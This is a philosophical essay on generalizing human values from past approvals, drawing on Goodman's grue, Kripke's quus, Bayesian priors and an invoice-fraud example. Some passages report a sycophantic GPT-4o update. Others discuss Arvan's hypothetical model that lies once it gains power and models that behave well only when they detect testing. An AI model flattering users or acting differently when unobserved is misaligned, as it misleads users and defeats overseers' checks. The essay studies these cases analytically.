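# Projectible and Gerrymandered Generalizations in Learning Human Values from Past Judgments

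## Approvals as evidence about new cases

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a system can learn what people want from evidence such as their choices, their ratings and the permissions they grant. The alternative is to write the rules in advance, but nobody knows how to do that for most of what people care about. A system that learns from past judgments, meaning the recorded approvals and refusals of the people it works for, will eventually face a novel case, one that differs from every judged case in some respect that might matter to the people judging. The system then has to extend those judgments to the new case, and there is always more than one way to do so.

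The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. He writes that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it, for example by running away from one. He represents a person's values as a function V, which assigns each outcome the value the person would put on it if they encountered it. The person has communicated something about only a small subset of these outcomes, S. A learner's model of the person can match V perfectly on S and still be wrong about everything outside it.

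This problem is separate from the ambiguity of behavior. A man who takes a can of anchovies off a shelf may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. A learner that always resolves such ambiguities correctly still has no information about the scorpion.

Statistics about other people help in some domains. Spotify can predict whether a listener will like a band they have never heard, because it has data on a great many other listeners. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this works in general. Many values depend on personal circumstances for which the population offers no good precedent, and some outcomes, such as the effects of a new technology, have no precedent at all. The problem also gets worse as systems become more capable. A program that picks the next song only has to be right about songs, while one that can change a great deal in the world has to be right about a great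 deal, including far-fetched catastrophes. (He does think the problem is soluble, because people's values hang together in a rational way.)

### What a record of judgments contains

The simplest judgment is a rating, such as a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer or a mark on a scale. Developers often prefer comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that they do so because a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

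From such comparisons developers train a reward model. In the most common kind, the Bradley–Terry model, every answer has a hidden score, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the chance to about 73 percent. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model's output as the probability that a text would be preferred to the other in a pair. The score has no meaning on its own, which limits its use as a measure of approval, since a person can prefer one answer to another and find both unacceptable.

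Permissions are closer to approval in the ordinary sense. An assistant asks before it acts, and the person allows or refuses. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that these decisions depend on the action's scope and risk, the task, and the environment. People also cared whether the action matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it. A log that records only "allowed" or "refused" leaves out these reasons.

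An approval predictor is a learned model that estimates whether a person would approve of a given action. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built one for data sharing in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They collected 7,563 decisions from 181 people about what an imaginary personal assistant could always share, and what it must never share, with various tools. The predictor gives a language model the person's own earlier decisions as examples, along with recommendations drawn from people who decided in similar ways. It was right on 85.1 percent of decisions it had not seen. This result is useful but less impressive than it looks, because participants had granted 5,244 of the requests, so always predicting approval would have been right 69 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4 percent when the predictor answered only the cases where it was most confident, about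 a quarter of the total.

The model's accuracy fell to 49 percent for one participant, who shared data freely for travel, health and smart-home tasks but tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social ones. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model wrongly extended the pattern it had learned in some domains to the others.

Records of past judgments are also less reliable than they look. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked over 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the pairs across three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair between 6 and 20 percent of the time, more often when the choice was hard. Some of these changes presumably come from fatigue and others from a real change of mind, but the choices alone are not enough to tell which. Inattention is another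 problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding tool approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes. Most prompts probably concern routine commands, but Anthropic suspects that many users approve them without reading, and the record does not distinguish those approvals from considered ones.

### Three rules that fit the same payments

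Suppose an assistant handles a small firm's bills. Until now it has brought every invoice to the owner, who has approved 200 payments and refused 20. Then an invoice arrives from a supplier she has paid many times. The format and amount are normal, but the bank account is new, and none of the 220 past decisions involved a known supplier changing its account.

Suppliers sometimes change banks for ordinary reasons, but thieves also break into or imitate suppliers' email accounts and send normal-looking invoices with the thieves' bank details. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) counts 305,033 incidents of this general type of fraud worldwide between October 2013 and December 2023, with exposed losses of about $55.5 billion, and advises people to verify any request to change account information through a second channel. The FBI puts losses in 2025 at $3 billion. The new account is therefore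 a difference that might matter to the owner, and the record contains no evidence about it.

The rule she has in mind is to pay for work done, and to pay the party who did it. The 20 invoices she refused were for work that nobody had ordered or that she had already paid for. Those invoices also happened to have an unusual format or be for large sums. A much simpler rule, to pay any invoice under $5,000 in the usual format, therefore fits the record just as well.

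A third rule, which nobody would think of unprompted, also fits the record. It matches the owner's rule for all 220 payments in the record and for any later payment to an account already in the record. For later payments to any other account, it reverses the owner's rule. Following it would mean refusing the new invoice if the account belonged to the supplier and paying it if the account belonged to a thief.

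The format-and-amount rule and the reversing rule both fit everything the assistant has seen, and both are wrong, but in different ways. The format-and-amount rule is a proxy for what the owner cares about, and the two usually coincide. Format and amount are ordinary categories of the kind philosophers call projectible, meaning that their past instances support expectations about unseen ones. A person could reasonably have guessed this rule, and a single genuine bill for $6,000, or a fake one for $300, would have shown that it was wrong.

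The reversing rule is a gerrymandered generalization. It groups past payments to honest suppliers with future payments to thieves, which have nothing relevant in common, so its success on the 220 payments doesn't support what it implies about new accounts. The best-known predicate of this type is "grue", invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A more varied record would not eliminate such rules. If the owner had already judged some changed accounts, another rule could fit those judgments too and start reversing at the first invoice in a foreign currency. Better-chosen examples can address a proxy, but dismissing a gerrymandered rule requires a reason other than the examples.

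### Hypotheses, priors and updating

Each of these rules is a hypothesis: a candidate rule that settles, for every possible case, whether people would approve. The standard account of how a learner should weigh hypotheses is Bayesian. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it, the account has two parts, degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability and a rule for revising them, called conditionalization. Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, sets out the vocabulary. The weight that a hypothesis H has before the evidence E comes in is its prior, P(H). Its weight afterwards is its posterior, P(H | E). The probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true, P(E | H), is the likelihood. Bayes' theorem connects them:

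P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The learner multiplies each rule's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the assistant starts with the invented priors below, which include a fourth rule, "approve everything". That rule makes a refusal impossible, so the owner's 20 refusals give it a likelihood of zero. The other three rules predict all of her decisions, so each has a likelihood of one. Their priors add up to 0.8, so rescaling divides each of them by 0.8.

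| Rule | Prior | After 220 decisions | If the new account is the supplier's | If it is a thief's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for work done, to the party who did it | 50% | 62.5% | Pay | Refuse |
| Pay in the usual format, under $5,000 | 25% | 31.25% | Pay | Pay |
| Reverse the owner's rule for new accounts | 5% | 6.25% | Refuse | Pay |
| Approve everything | 20% | 0% | Pay | Pay |

The record eliminates one rule. The probabilities of the other three were in the ratio 10 to 5 to 1 before the evidence and remain so after it, and another 2,000 decisions of the same sort would not change that. If the assistant favors the owner's rule over the reversing one, that preference comes entirely from the prior.

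Noise in the answers makes little difference. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer at random one time in ten, which is within the range that Keswani and colleagues observed for changed answers. Each refusal is then nine times less likely under "approve everything" than under her actual rule, so twenty refusals are 9^20 (about 12 billion billion) times less likely. The other three rules remain tied because each answer in the record has the same probability under all three.

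If the assistant knew that the account on the new invoice was a thief's, it would still put the chance of approval at 37.5 percent, the combined weight of the two rules that would allow payment. The owner would put it at zero. If the assistant knew that the account was the supplier's, its estimate would be 93.75 percent. If it thinks the account is nine times as likely to be the supplier's as a thief's, its estimate is about 88 percent. This estimate combines uncertainty about which rule the owner follows with uncertainty about whose account it is. A phone call to the supplier would settle whose account it is but would not reduce the uncertainty about the rule.

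### What a prediction of approval is about

"Would approve" is ambiguous. An approval predictor might predict what the person would say now, what they would say after reflection with full information, or what is right. Late on a Friday, the owner sees a familiar name on an ordinary invoice and says yes. She would have said no if she had called the supplier and learned that the account was not theirs. What is right can differ from both answers. Even with all the facts and after long thought, she might hold back money from a small supplier who badly needs it, simply because she can, and stand by that decision even though it is wrong.

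*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) draws much the same distinctions, among others, between the preferences people reveal in their behavior, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, and what an agent morally ought to do. Behavior is reliable evidence only about choices people actually face, so it is a poor guide to emergencies. Informed preferences avoid many mistakes, but a person can be fully informed and reason well yet still have harmful aims, a point that goes back to David Hume. So no number of correct predictions about what people would say can establish what is right. The main concern here is predicting what people would say, on the spot or after reflection.

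Most records capture on-the-spot answers, and there is decent evidence that these can mislead. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that people say they want accurate answers from AI but, when rating particular answers, reward what feels right given their existing beliefs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for which the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. The people who tried the new version in a small test seemed to like it, but it flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and called the launch a mistake. The ratings were one of several changes, though OpenAI thinks they probably made the problem worse.

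In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at over half a million conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received thumbs-up ratings at above-average rates. The rate was well below average when users had gone on to act against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it, but it was still above average when they had adopted false beliefs. Most likely, users gave low ratings when they regretted their actions but didn't notice when their new beliefs were false. The study cannot establish that users liked the distortion itself, because the ratings cover whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

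What a person would approve of on reflection is hard to specify. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person, looking back, supports what happened, so the answer depends on when they look back. De Font-Reaulx considers someone who values smoking only because they believe it is harmless, and leaves open whether a machine should serve the wish they have or the one they would have if they knew better. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* proposes systems that act on predicted approval, meaning the rating a person would give an action "if he considered it at length". Because very long reflection might change the person's priorities in surprising ways, the essay suggests a few hours of thought under normal conditions.

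A short phone call would be enough to check the invoice. A model that perfectly predicts the answer the owner would give on Friday will pay the new account, because she would have paid it. When the real supplier asks for its money, she will find out about the thief and consider the payment a mistake. To predict the answer she would give after a phone call, the assistant needs to know how she would judge facts that none of her 220 decisions involved.

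## Grue and the many rules that fit past judgments

The rule that reverses the owner's verdicts for new accounts copies an example by Nelson Goodman, who called his problem the new riddle of induction. The old riddle, David Hume's, is that nothing guarantees the next case will be like the earlier ones, however many people have seen. Goodman accepted this and asked what distinguishes the past regularities people expect to continue from the ones they don't. The fact that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a reason to think other pieces will, but the fact that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to think the man next to him is. Goodman also reminded a lecture audience that every word they had heard from him so far came before the lecture's final sentence, and said he hoped they did not expect the same of every word still to come.

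### Green, grue and bleen

Shottenkirk (2009), in *Nominalism and Its Aftermath*, quotes Goodman's definition of "grue", which depends on a future time t. A thing is grue if and only if it is either examined before t and green, or not examined before t and blue.

Suppose that t has not arrived and that every emerald anyone has examined is green. Two hypotheses then fit the evidence:

- All emeralds are green.
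- All emeralds are grue.

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so it is an instance of both hypotheses. As with the payment rules, the evidence does not change the ratio of their probabilities. The hypotheses differ about emeralds that nobody examines before t, which are green on one hypothesis and blue on the other. "Green if examined before t, otherwise red" fits the evidence equally well. For any color, there is a hypothesis that fits every emerald examined so far and predicts that color for the rest.

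In Goodman's version, no stone changes color. An emerald examined before t stays both green and grue forever. In other versions, such as the one in Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), emeralds turn from green to blue on a certain date. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, compares the two kinds of version and agrees with earlier work that the core of the riddle is the same in both.

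Most people's first reaction is that grue is a cheat because its definition mentions a time. Goodman's answer uses a second invented predicate, "bleen", which swaps the colors:

| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green things | grue | bleen |
| Blue things | bleen | grue |

*Goodman's new riddle of induction* shows that green can be defined in terms of grue and bleen: a thing is green if and only if it is grue and someone has already examined it, or it is bleen and nobody has. For a person who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", it is green whose definition mentions a time. The objection that grue's definition mentions a time therefore works only for someone who already treats green as basic, and whether to do so is the point in dispute.

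The philosopher Richard Swinburne gave a better version of the objection. A person can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but can't tell that it is grue without knowing when someone first examined it. This difference holds whatever words people start with, and for emeralds it seems a decent reason to prefer green.

### The same trick with invoices

An invoice is "proper" if the owner's rule allows payment and "bogus" if it does not. Two more predicates follow Goodman's pattern. An invoice is "progus" if its account is in the record of 220 decisions and the invoice is proper, or if its account is not in the record and the invoice is bogus. Otherwise it is "boper".

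The owner approved 200 proper invoices and refused 20 bogus ones. The accounts on all these invoices are in the record, so it is equally true that she approved 200 progus invoices and refused 20 boper ones. "Pay progus invoices" states the reversing rule in different words.

The mention of the record in the definition of "progus" is not enough reason to reject it, because which definitions mention the record depends on which predicates the learner starts with. A learner that started with "progus" and "boper" would have to mention the record to define "proper". It would define an invoice as proper if and only if it is progus and its account is in the record, or it is boper and its account is not.

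Swinburne's test is less useful here than it was for emeralds. The assistant has to check its log to tell whether an invoice is progus, but a ban on rules that depend on the log would also exclude sensible ones, such as "call the supplier before paying into an account we have never used". People who give permissions often care about dates and histories, whereas nobody has a reason to care when someone first looked at an emerald. For example, budgets run out in December, and a contractor's access ends with the project. A learner that ruled out all such conditions in advance would get many ordinary approvals wrong.

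### Counting the rules that are left

The progus rule is one of a great many. Suppose five yes-or-no features describe an invoice: whether the supplier did the work, the firm has already paid for it, the format is usual, the account belongs to the supplier, and the account is in the record. That makes 2^5 = 32 possible cases. A complete rule gives one of two verdicts on every case, so there are 2^32 complete rules, or about 4.3 billion.

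Suppose a person has judged 20 of 32 distinct cases. A rule that fits must match those 20 verdicts but can give any verdict on the other 12 cases, so 2^12 = 4,096 rules fit. For any unjudged case, these rules can be grouped into pairs that differ only on that case. One rule in each pair approves and the other refuses, so exactly 2,048 approve. The split stays even as more cases are judged. After 31 cases, two rules are left, and they disagree about the last one.

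The owner's record leaves even more rules open. All 220 of her decisions involve accounts in the record, so they cover at most 16 of the 32 cases, and at least 65,536 rules fit her decisions.

A learner that gives every rule the same prior will put the chance of approval at 50 percent for every case it has not seen, no matter how many others it has. It can memorize but it can't generalize. Now suppose that it gives all its weight to just 12 rules: approve everything, refuse everything, and for each of the five features, approve only when the feature is present or only when it is absent. Any two of these rules disagree about at least 16 of the 32 cases, so no two of them can both match 20 distinct judgments. At most one survives, and it decides all 12 remaining cases. The same 20 judgments that settled nothing under equal priors can settle everything under these. (They may settle it wrongly.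 If the person's real rule is not among the 12, the learner will end up either with no rule at all or with a wrong one.)

The counting argument proves that judgments without a prior determine nothing about unjudged cases, but it doesn't prove that all priors are equally good. Giving every complete rule equal weight is itself a prior. It amounts to believing that a person's verdict on one invoice has no bearing on their verdict on any other. That is very implausible, because people usually approve things for reasons that apply to more than one case.

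Learning theory has a general version of this result. It measures the flexibility of a set of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases on which the rules in the set can produce every possible pattern of verdicts. The set of all 2^32 rules has a VC dimension of 32, and the set of 12 rules has a VC dimension of 3. Even an infinite set can have a low one. "Approve amounts between a and b" covers infinitely many rules, but its VC dimension is only 2, because no single range can include a small amount and a large one while leaving out an amount in between. Aaronson gives a theorem on how many examples are enough:

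m = (K × VC dimension / ε) × ln(1 / (δε))

Here K is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, any rule in the set that fits all m examples will be wrong about at most a fraction ε of new cases. If the VC dimension is infinite, no finite number of examples is enough for every situation.

The theorem applies only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, a condition that matters a great deal for approvals. Aaronson considers this the most serious drawback of the basic theory, which he compares to a student preparing for an exam with last year's problems. If an assistant's examples never include a new account, the theorem gives no guarantee about new accounts, even if the assistant's set of rules is small.

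### Simplicity and the choice of language

The usual way to choose among rules that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) describes this principle, Occam's razor, as learning theory's answer to Goodman. A Bayesian learner can apply it by giving rules with longer descriptions lower priors, for instance by halving the prior with every additional bit. The progus rule, written out in ordinary terms, then gets a much lower prior than "Pay proper invoices" because it needs a clause about new accounts and another that reverses the verdict.

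Goodman replies that a rule's length depends on the language. In a language that has "progus" and "boper" as basic words, "pay progus invoices" is the short rule, and the owner's rule becomes "pay progus invoices if the account is in the record and boper ones if it is not". In the extreme case, which Scorzato describes, anyone can combine all the laws of a theory into one invented quantity, Ξ, and restate the theory as Ξ = 0, so that every theory, however crazy, is as short as any other.

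Aaronson compares a language built on "grue" to a programming language that lacks multiplication and has only the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A sensible programmer would either switch languages or define multiplication in terms of F once and never think about F again. Likewise, a speaker of the grue language can define "green" at the start and use it from then on. Translating between two such languages therefore lengthens a description by at most a fixed amount or a fixed factor. This overhead matters less as the things to be learned get more complex, so Aaronson concludes that grue is a "small-n effect".

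For approvals, though, n may well be small. Suppose the owner's rule is 40 bits shorter than the progus rule in ordinary language and 40 bits longer in the progus language. A learner that uses ordinary language starts with odds of about a trillion to one in favor of the owner's rule, and a learner that uses the progus language starts with the same odds against it. The 220 decisions don't change either figure, and only judgments about new accounts can. If the owner answers wrongly one time in ten, each answer that follows her rule multiplies the odds in its favor by nine. The progus learner needs 13 such answers in a row before her rule becomes the more probable one, and until then it predicts that she will approve payments to thieves.

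A similar point appears in *Law without law* (2017), a work on the foundations of physics. It considers a yes-or-no test and a grue-like copy that gives the opposite answer once an observer's history has passed some very large length N. It proves that a regularity which has held for long enough will probably continue. This theorem applies to both tests, which seems to imply contradictory predictions after N. The contradiction disappears because the theorem covers only histories that are long enough, and it does not specify how long that is. An observer who has not yet reached N therefore cannot use it to decide which test to trust.

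Aaronson also allows an exception to his argument: if one language can express things that another cannot, descriptions may become enormously longer in translation. To someone who had never learned differential equations, Newton's mechanics would look like a huge table of numbers, no neater than the epicycles of ancient astronomy. Likewise, a learner that could not represent who owns an account could only store the owner's rule as a list of approved account numbers, and would have no basis for judging a new number.

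Trained networks may well have a different vocabulary from people. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects Goodman's riddle to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Researchers trace these errors to features that networks detect but humans find incomprehensible. If so, a rule that is short in a network's vocabulary could be very long in a person's, and vice versa.

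Scorzato thinks that simplicity can still work if there are limits on what a theory can treat as a direct measurement. A single direct measurement gives a central value with one unbroken range of error around it. A thermometer can show 20 ± 1 degrees, but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Suppose someone measures the color of a newly found emerald at almost exactly time t, with a small uncertainty about both the color and the time. The result is one small region in terms of green and blue, but it splits in two in terms of grue and bleen, because a green stone is grue if measured just before t and bleen if measured just after. So nobody can measure grue directly with the same precision, at least not without new physical laws, and a theory that uses grue has to define it from color and time. Scorzato measures a theory's complexity by its shortest formulation, but counts only formulations that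 allow the same measurements with the same precision. This excludes Ξ = 0 in general and makes the grue theory longer than the green one.

This is a good answer for emeralds, but it seems unlikely to help with invoices. No instrument measures whether an invoice is proper, and an assistant can check without error whether an account is in its log. One of Scorzato's practical points does apply to invoices. Long after t, nobody could tell whether a green emerald was grue unless someone had recorded when people first saw it. An assistant that lost its log would have the same trouble with "progus", though assistants usually keep their logs.

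So simplicity does rule out gerrymandered rules for a learner that already has a sensible vocabulary. What makes a vocabulary sensible is a separate question. Goodman's answer was entrenchment, meaning how often people have used a predicate in past predictions. Others have appealed to natural kinds.

### Preferences joined from two halves

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has a version of grue for preferences. In his setup, a system either does A or doesn't, and a person then makes a choice. Sometimes one preference explains the person's choice in both cases. For example, someone who wants a matching pair of shoes will reach for the right shoe if the system hands them the left one, and for the left shoe if it hands them the right one.

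In other cases the system's action seems to change what the person wants. Suppose that an assistant can enroll the owner in a network of ambitious founders. If it does, she will come to care about growth above all, and if it doesn't, she will keep the firm small and go home at five. Write R₁ for the reward function that describes her in the first case and R₂ for the one that describes her in the second. It is always possible to join them:

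R = I × R₁ + (1 − I) × R₂

where I is 1 if the assistant enrolls her and 0 if it does not. R has the same form as "green if examined before t, otherwise blue". It fits all her behavior, and Armstrong argues that logic alone cannot distinguish it from a natural preference such as wanting matching shoes. He does think that complexity can. In the natural case the two halves are essentially the same function, even though the person acts differently.

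The joined function R also leaves open how to weigh R₁ against R₂, which is dangerous. Multiplying R₂ by any positive number μ doesn't change the choices R predicts, because the owner only ever acts on one half at a time. But the assistant compares the halves when it decides whether to enroll her. Suppose growth scores 10 on R₁ and a quiet life scores 8 on R₂. The assistant enrolls her if μ = 1 but not if μ = 2, because the quiet life is then worth 16. Nothing she does afterwards could show which μ was right. Armstrong would have the system stop at such points and consult the person's preferences about what to prefer. That seems right, because otherwise the assistant would use an arbitrary number to decide who she will become.

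### Whether there is a right answer to find

Goodman's riddle takes for granted that there is a fact about emeralds and asks which hypothesis the evidence supports. Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein raises a stranger doubt, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out in detail. Imagine a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" they had always meant another function, "quus":

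x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

If so, the answer that fits their past usage is 5. All of their earlier sums are the same on either reading.

This differs from grue because better evidence would not help. The skeptic allows the person a perfect memory and access to every fact about their own mind and behavior, and then asks which of those facts makes it true that they meant plus. The skeptic rejects the obvious candidate, the person's disposition to answer 125 if asked, for two reasons. People have dispositions only for numbers small enough to handle, so the skeptic can redefine quus to depart from addition above that size. People are also disposed to make mistakes. On a Friday afternoon the owner is disposed to approve the thief's invoice, but that doesn't mean her rule permits it. Simplicity doesn't help either, because it can favor one hypothesis about what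 a person meant over another, but the skeptic claims there is no fact for such hypotheses to be about.

Much of this doubt is harmless to a system that only predicts the owner's approvals. She will either approve the invoice or reject it, so a prediction can be right or wrong even if no fact determines what she meant by her earlier approvals. The doubt matters more for a system that tries to follow her rule, or to catch cases where her answer would be a mistake by her own standards.

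Her past approvals can't provide that standard alone, since they also fit the progus rule, but her purposes often can. She was paying people for their work, and a thief has done none, so that case is fairly clear. But suppose that two partners did a job together and have since fallen out, and each sends a bill for the full amount with a different account. "Pay the party who did the work" doesn't determine whom to pay, and perhaps nothing else in her mind does either, because she has never thought about such a case. If she decides to pay half to each, she is adding to her rule. Someone who predicted that she would pay the partner who wrote first would have been wrong about what she would do, but wouldn't have misread what she had meant.

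Wittgenstein said that taking the next step in a series is more like a decision than an intuition, then added that it is more helpful to say we all do it the same way. Kripke's solution is similar, in that an answer is correct if it survives correction by a community of people who use the rule. The philosophers José Antonio Pérez-Escobar and Deniz Sarikaya apply the idea to AI. In their view, no instruction determines its own application, even in mathematics, and people understand each other's instructions because they share psychological traits, social groups and a culture. Someone told to "leave the room and don't leave the room" may correctly take this to mean they should stay but let their mind wander, while a machine would need further explanation. They conclude that clearer instructions will help only to a limited extent, and that AI training should draw on the way people use rules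 in context. In the invoice example, the AI would learn from what bookkeepers generally do when a supplier's account changes, as well as from one owner's log.

Shared practice explains well what makes an answer correct, but it doesn't solve Goodman's problem for the learner. The community's past corrections are also a finite record, and a progus-like rule fits them. Unlike a log, though, a community has members who can respond to the next case. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, make a similar contrast between a speaker, whom an ongoing practice holds to a rule, and a language model under test, which faces only a benchmark, a fixed set of past judgments. They also found that models which added numbers almost perfectly at the lengths seen in training failed abruptly at longer lengths. Several known remedies increased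 the length at which the models failed, but the drop was still sudden. These tests used arithmetic, where everyone agrees on the right answer. If a learner goes wrong about approvals, nobody may notice until a person looks at the case.

### Arvan's impossibility argument

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, draws a sweeping conclusion from Goodman and Kripke. He argued in a paper in the journal *AI & Society*, and then in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, that reliably aligning language models with human values is impossible. His argument goes roughly as follows:

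1. A language model could have learned any of an effectively infinite number of functions, because people can put it in endlessly many situations.
2. The models are so complex that researchers must work out which function a model has learned largely by observing its outputs and its internal activity.
3. Those observations cover a tiny part of the possible situations. No safety test has given a model actual power over humanity, for example.
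4. For every aligned function that fits the observations, there are infinitely many misaligned functions that fit them too, because they behave identically until some later time or event.
5. Testing can therefore never give a reliable reason to think that a model is aligned, and misalignment is always far more probable than alignment.

Arvan's example compares a model that tells humans the truth with one that does so until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lies. That date has passed, but the example works equally well with a later one.

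The fourth premise restates Goodman's riddle, and it is true. But the conclusion follows only if functions that fit equally well are equally probable, which would make the more numerous kind more probable. This is the equal prior from the counting argument. After 20 judged cases, it gives the person's real rule a probability of 1 in 4,096, and so gives the learner a 99.98 percent probability of being "misaligned", whatever the 20 judgments were. With infinitely many functions, it isn't clear what it means for one kind to be more numerous. There are also infinitely many aligned functions that fit, such as telling the truth and switching to British spelling at some future date.

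Arvan's argument would also prove too much, because it would imply that nobody could ever learn what anyone else values. A woman who has known her husband for 30 years has seen him in only a tiny fraction of the situations he could be in. "He is kind" fits everything she has seen, but so does "he is kind until next March", and so does the same sentence with any later month. By Arvan's reasoning, she could have no good reason to think him kind.

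Arvan partly accepts the comparison. He writes that people keep one another in line through police, military and social practices that reward good behavior and deter bad, and that AI will need the same treatment. But relying on these incentives also depends on induction. Fines work only if people who have avoided them in the past go on avoiding them, and the evidence fits just as well with the hypothesis that people respond to fines only until next March. If Arvan can dismiss that hypothesis, others can dismiss the gerrymandered hypotheses about language models for the same kind of reason.

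People have weaker grounds for a confident prior about a language model than the woman has for one about her husband. He has the same kind of body and brain as other people she has known, and he grew up among people who taught him what kindness is, while much less of this applies to a language model.

Arvan also says, independently of grue, that models can detect when researchers are testing them and give the answers the researchers hope for. "Behaves well while someone is watching" is a familiar pattern in employees and in drivers near speed cameras, not a gerrymandered rule, so it deserves a substantial prior. Tests that a model recognizes as tests cannot distinguish this rule from genuine good behavior. But unlike with the rules that have arbitrary dates, researchers can look for evidence about this one now by observing what a model does when nothing suggests that anyone is watching.

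## Entrenchment as a test of which categories to extend

Goodman's answer to his riddle was that people have long made predictions about green things but not about grue things. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) he turned this observation into a test, which eliminates a hypothesis when it competes with one whose predicates have been used much more often in past predictions.

### How the test eliminates a hypothesis

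The test first uses the evidence to select hypotheses that are supported, unviolated and unexhausted. A hypothesis is supported if people have examined some of its instances and found that they fit, violated if some instance has failed to fit, and exhausted if no unexamined instances remain. The owner's 20 refusals violate "approve everything". "She approved every proper invoice in the record" is true but exhausted, so it predicts nothing. The owner's rule, the format-and-amount rule and the reversing rule all meet the three conditions.

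The next stage compares entrenchment. People project a hypothesis when they adopt it after checking some but not all of its instances. Each projection further entrenches the predicates in the hypothesis, and equally entrenches any other predicate that picks out the same things. Entrenchment therefore belongs to a class of things, whatever people call it, so a newly coined synonym for "green" would immediately be as entrenched as "green".

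Howard Kahane's *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) argued that the theory failed to solve the riddle. Goodman revised his rules in 1970 with Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler. Under the revised rules, a hypothesis overrides a conflicting one if it is better entrenched and doesn't conflict with any hypothesis that is better entrenched still. A hypothesis is projectible if every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. If two hypotheses conflict and neither is overridden, neither is projectible.

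"Proper" is a label made up for the payments example, but the class it names is old, because people have always sorted bills into those they owe and those they don't. Nobody has made predictions with "progus". The owner's rule and the reversing rule conflict over every new account, so the owner's rule overrides the other. Which word a learner treats as basic doesn't matter, because the test is based on what people have actually predicted.

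The format-and-amount rule also passes the entrenchment test, because clerks have long used standard forms and spending limits, and Goodman meant his comparison only for clear differences in entrenchment. This rule and the owner's rule disagree about a thief's normal-looking invoice, and neither overrides the other. With the earlier probabilities, dropping the reversing rule raises the probability of the owner's rule from 62.5 to 66.7 percent. If the assistant knows that the account belongs to a thief, its estimate of the chance of approval falls only from 37.5 to 33.3 percent, and the remaining error comes from the format-and-amount rule.

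Goodman's test allows people to introduce new predicates, as long as these don't conflict with better entrenched ones. A new predicate can also inherit entrenchment from a parent, which is a predicate that applies to whole classes. Suppose the firm hires a joiner called Hallam. Nobody has ever made a prediction about Hallam's invoices, but bookkeepers constantly make predictions about "the invoices of a single supplier". Hallam's invoices are one of the classes this phrase applies to, so "Hallam's invoices" inherits some of its entrenchment.

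Parent predicates also produce overhypotheses, which are beliefs about what kind of rule to expect. "Each supplier's invoices all name one bank account" is an overhypothesis of "Hallam's invoices all name account 4417". The owner's record supports it, because no known supplier in the record has changed its account. One invoice from Hallam is therefore enough to create a firm expectation that the next will name the same account. The amounts vary, so an invoice for $900 creates no similar expectation about the next amount. A changed account therefore deserves attention, although the overhypothesis does not determine what the owner would do about it.

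### "Cruel", "promised" and "consented"

Moral predicates have long histories of use too. Someone who learns that a neighbor is cruel to his dog will expect other people to condemn the neighbor and may not leave a child with him. A predicate that covers cruel acts until next March and kind ones afterwards has no such history, so the test eliminates it. Most real disputes, however, are between two ordinary categories.

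English crowds once paid to watch dogs attack a chained bear, and many of them would have condemned anyone who treated a child that way. Their judgments about children fit both the category "cruel to a person" and the category "cruel to anything that can suffer". In 1800, a count of the past predictions that used each category would hardly have favored the wider one, yet Parliament banned bear-baiting in 1835.

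"Promised" has a similar ambiguity. A builder says he will try to come on Monday, knows the customer will take the day off work, and doesn't come. Past complaints about broken promises fit both "he said he would" and "he knowingly let someone rely on him", but only the second description applies to the builder.

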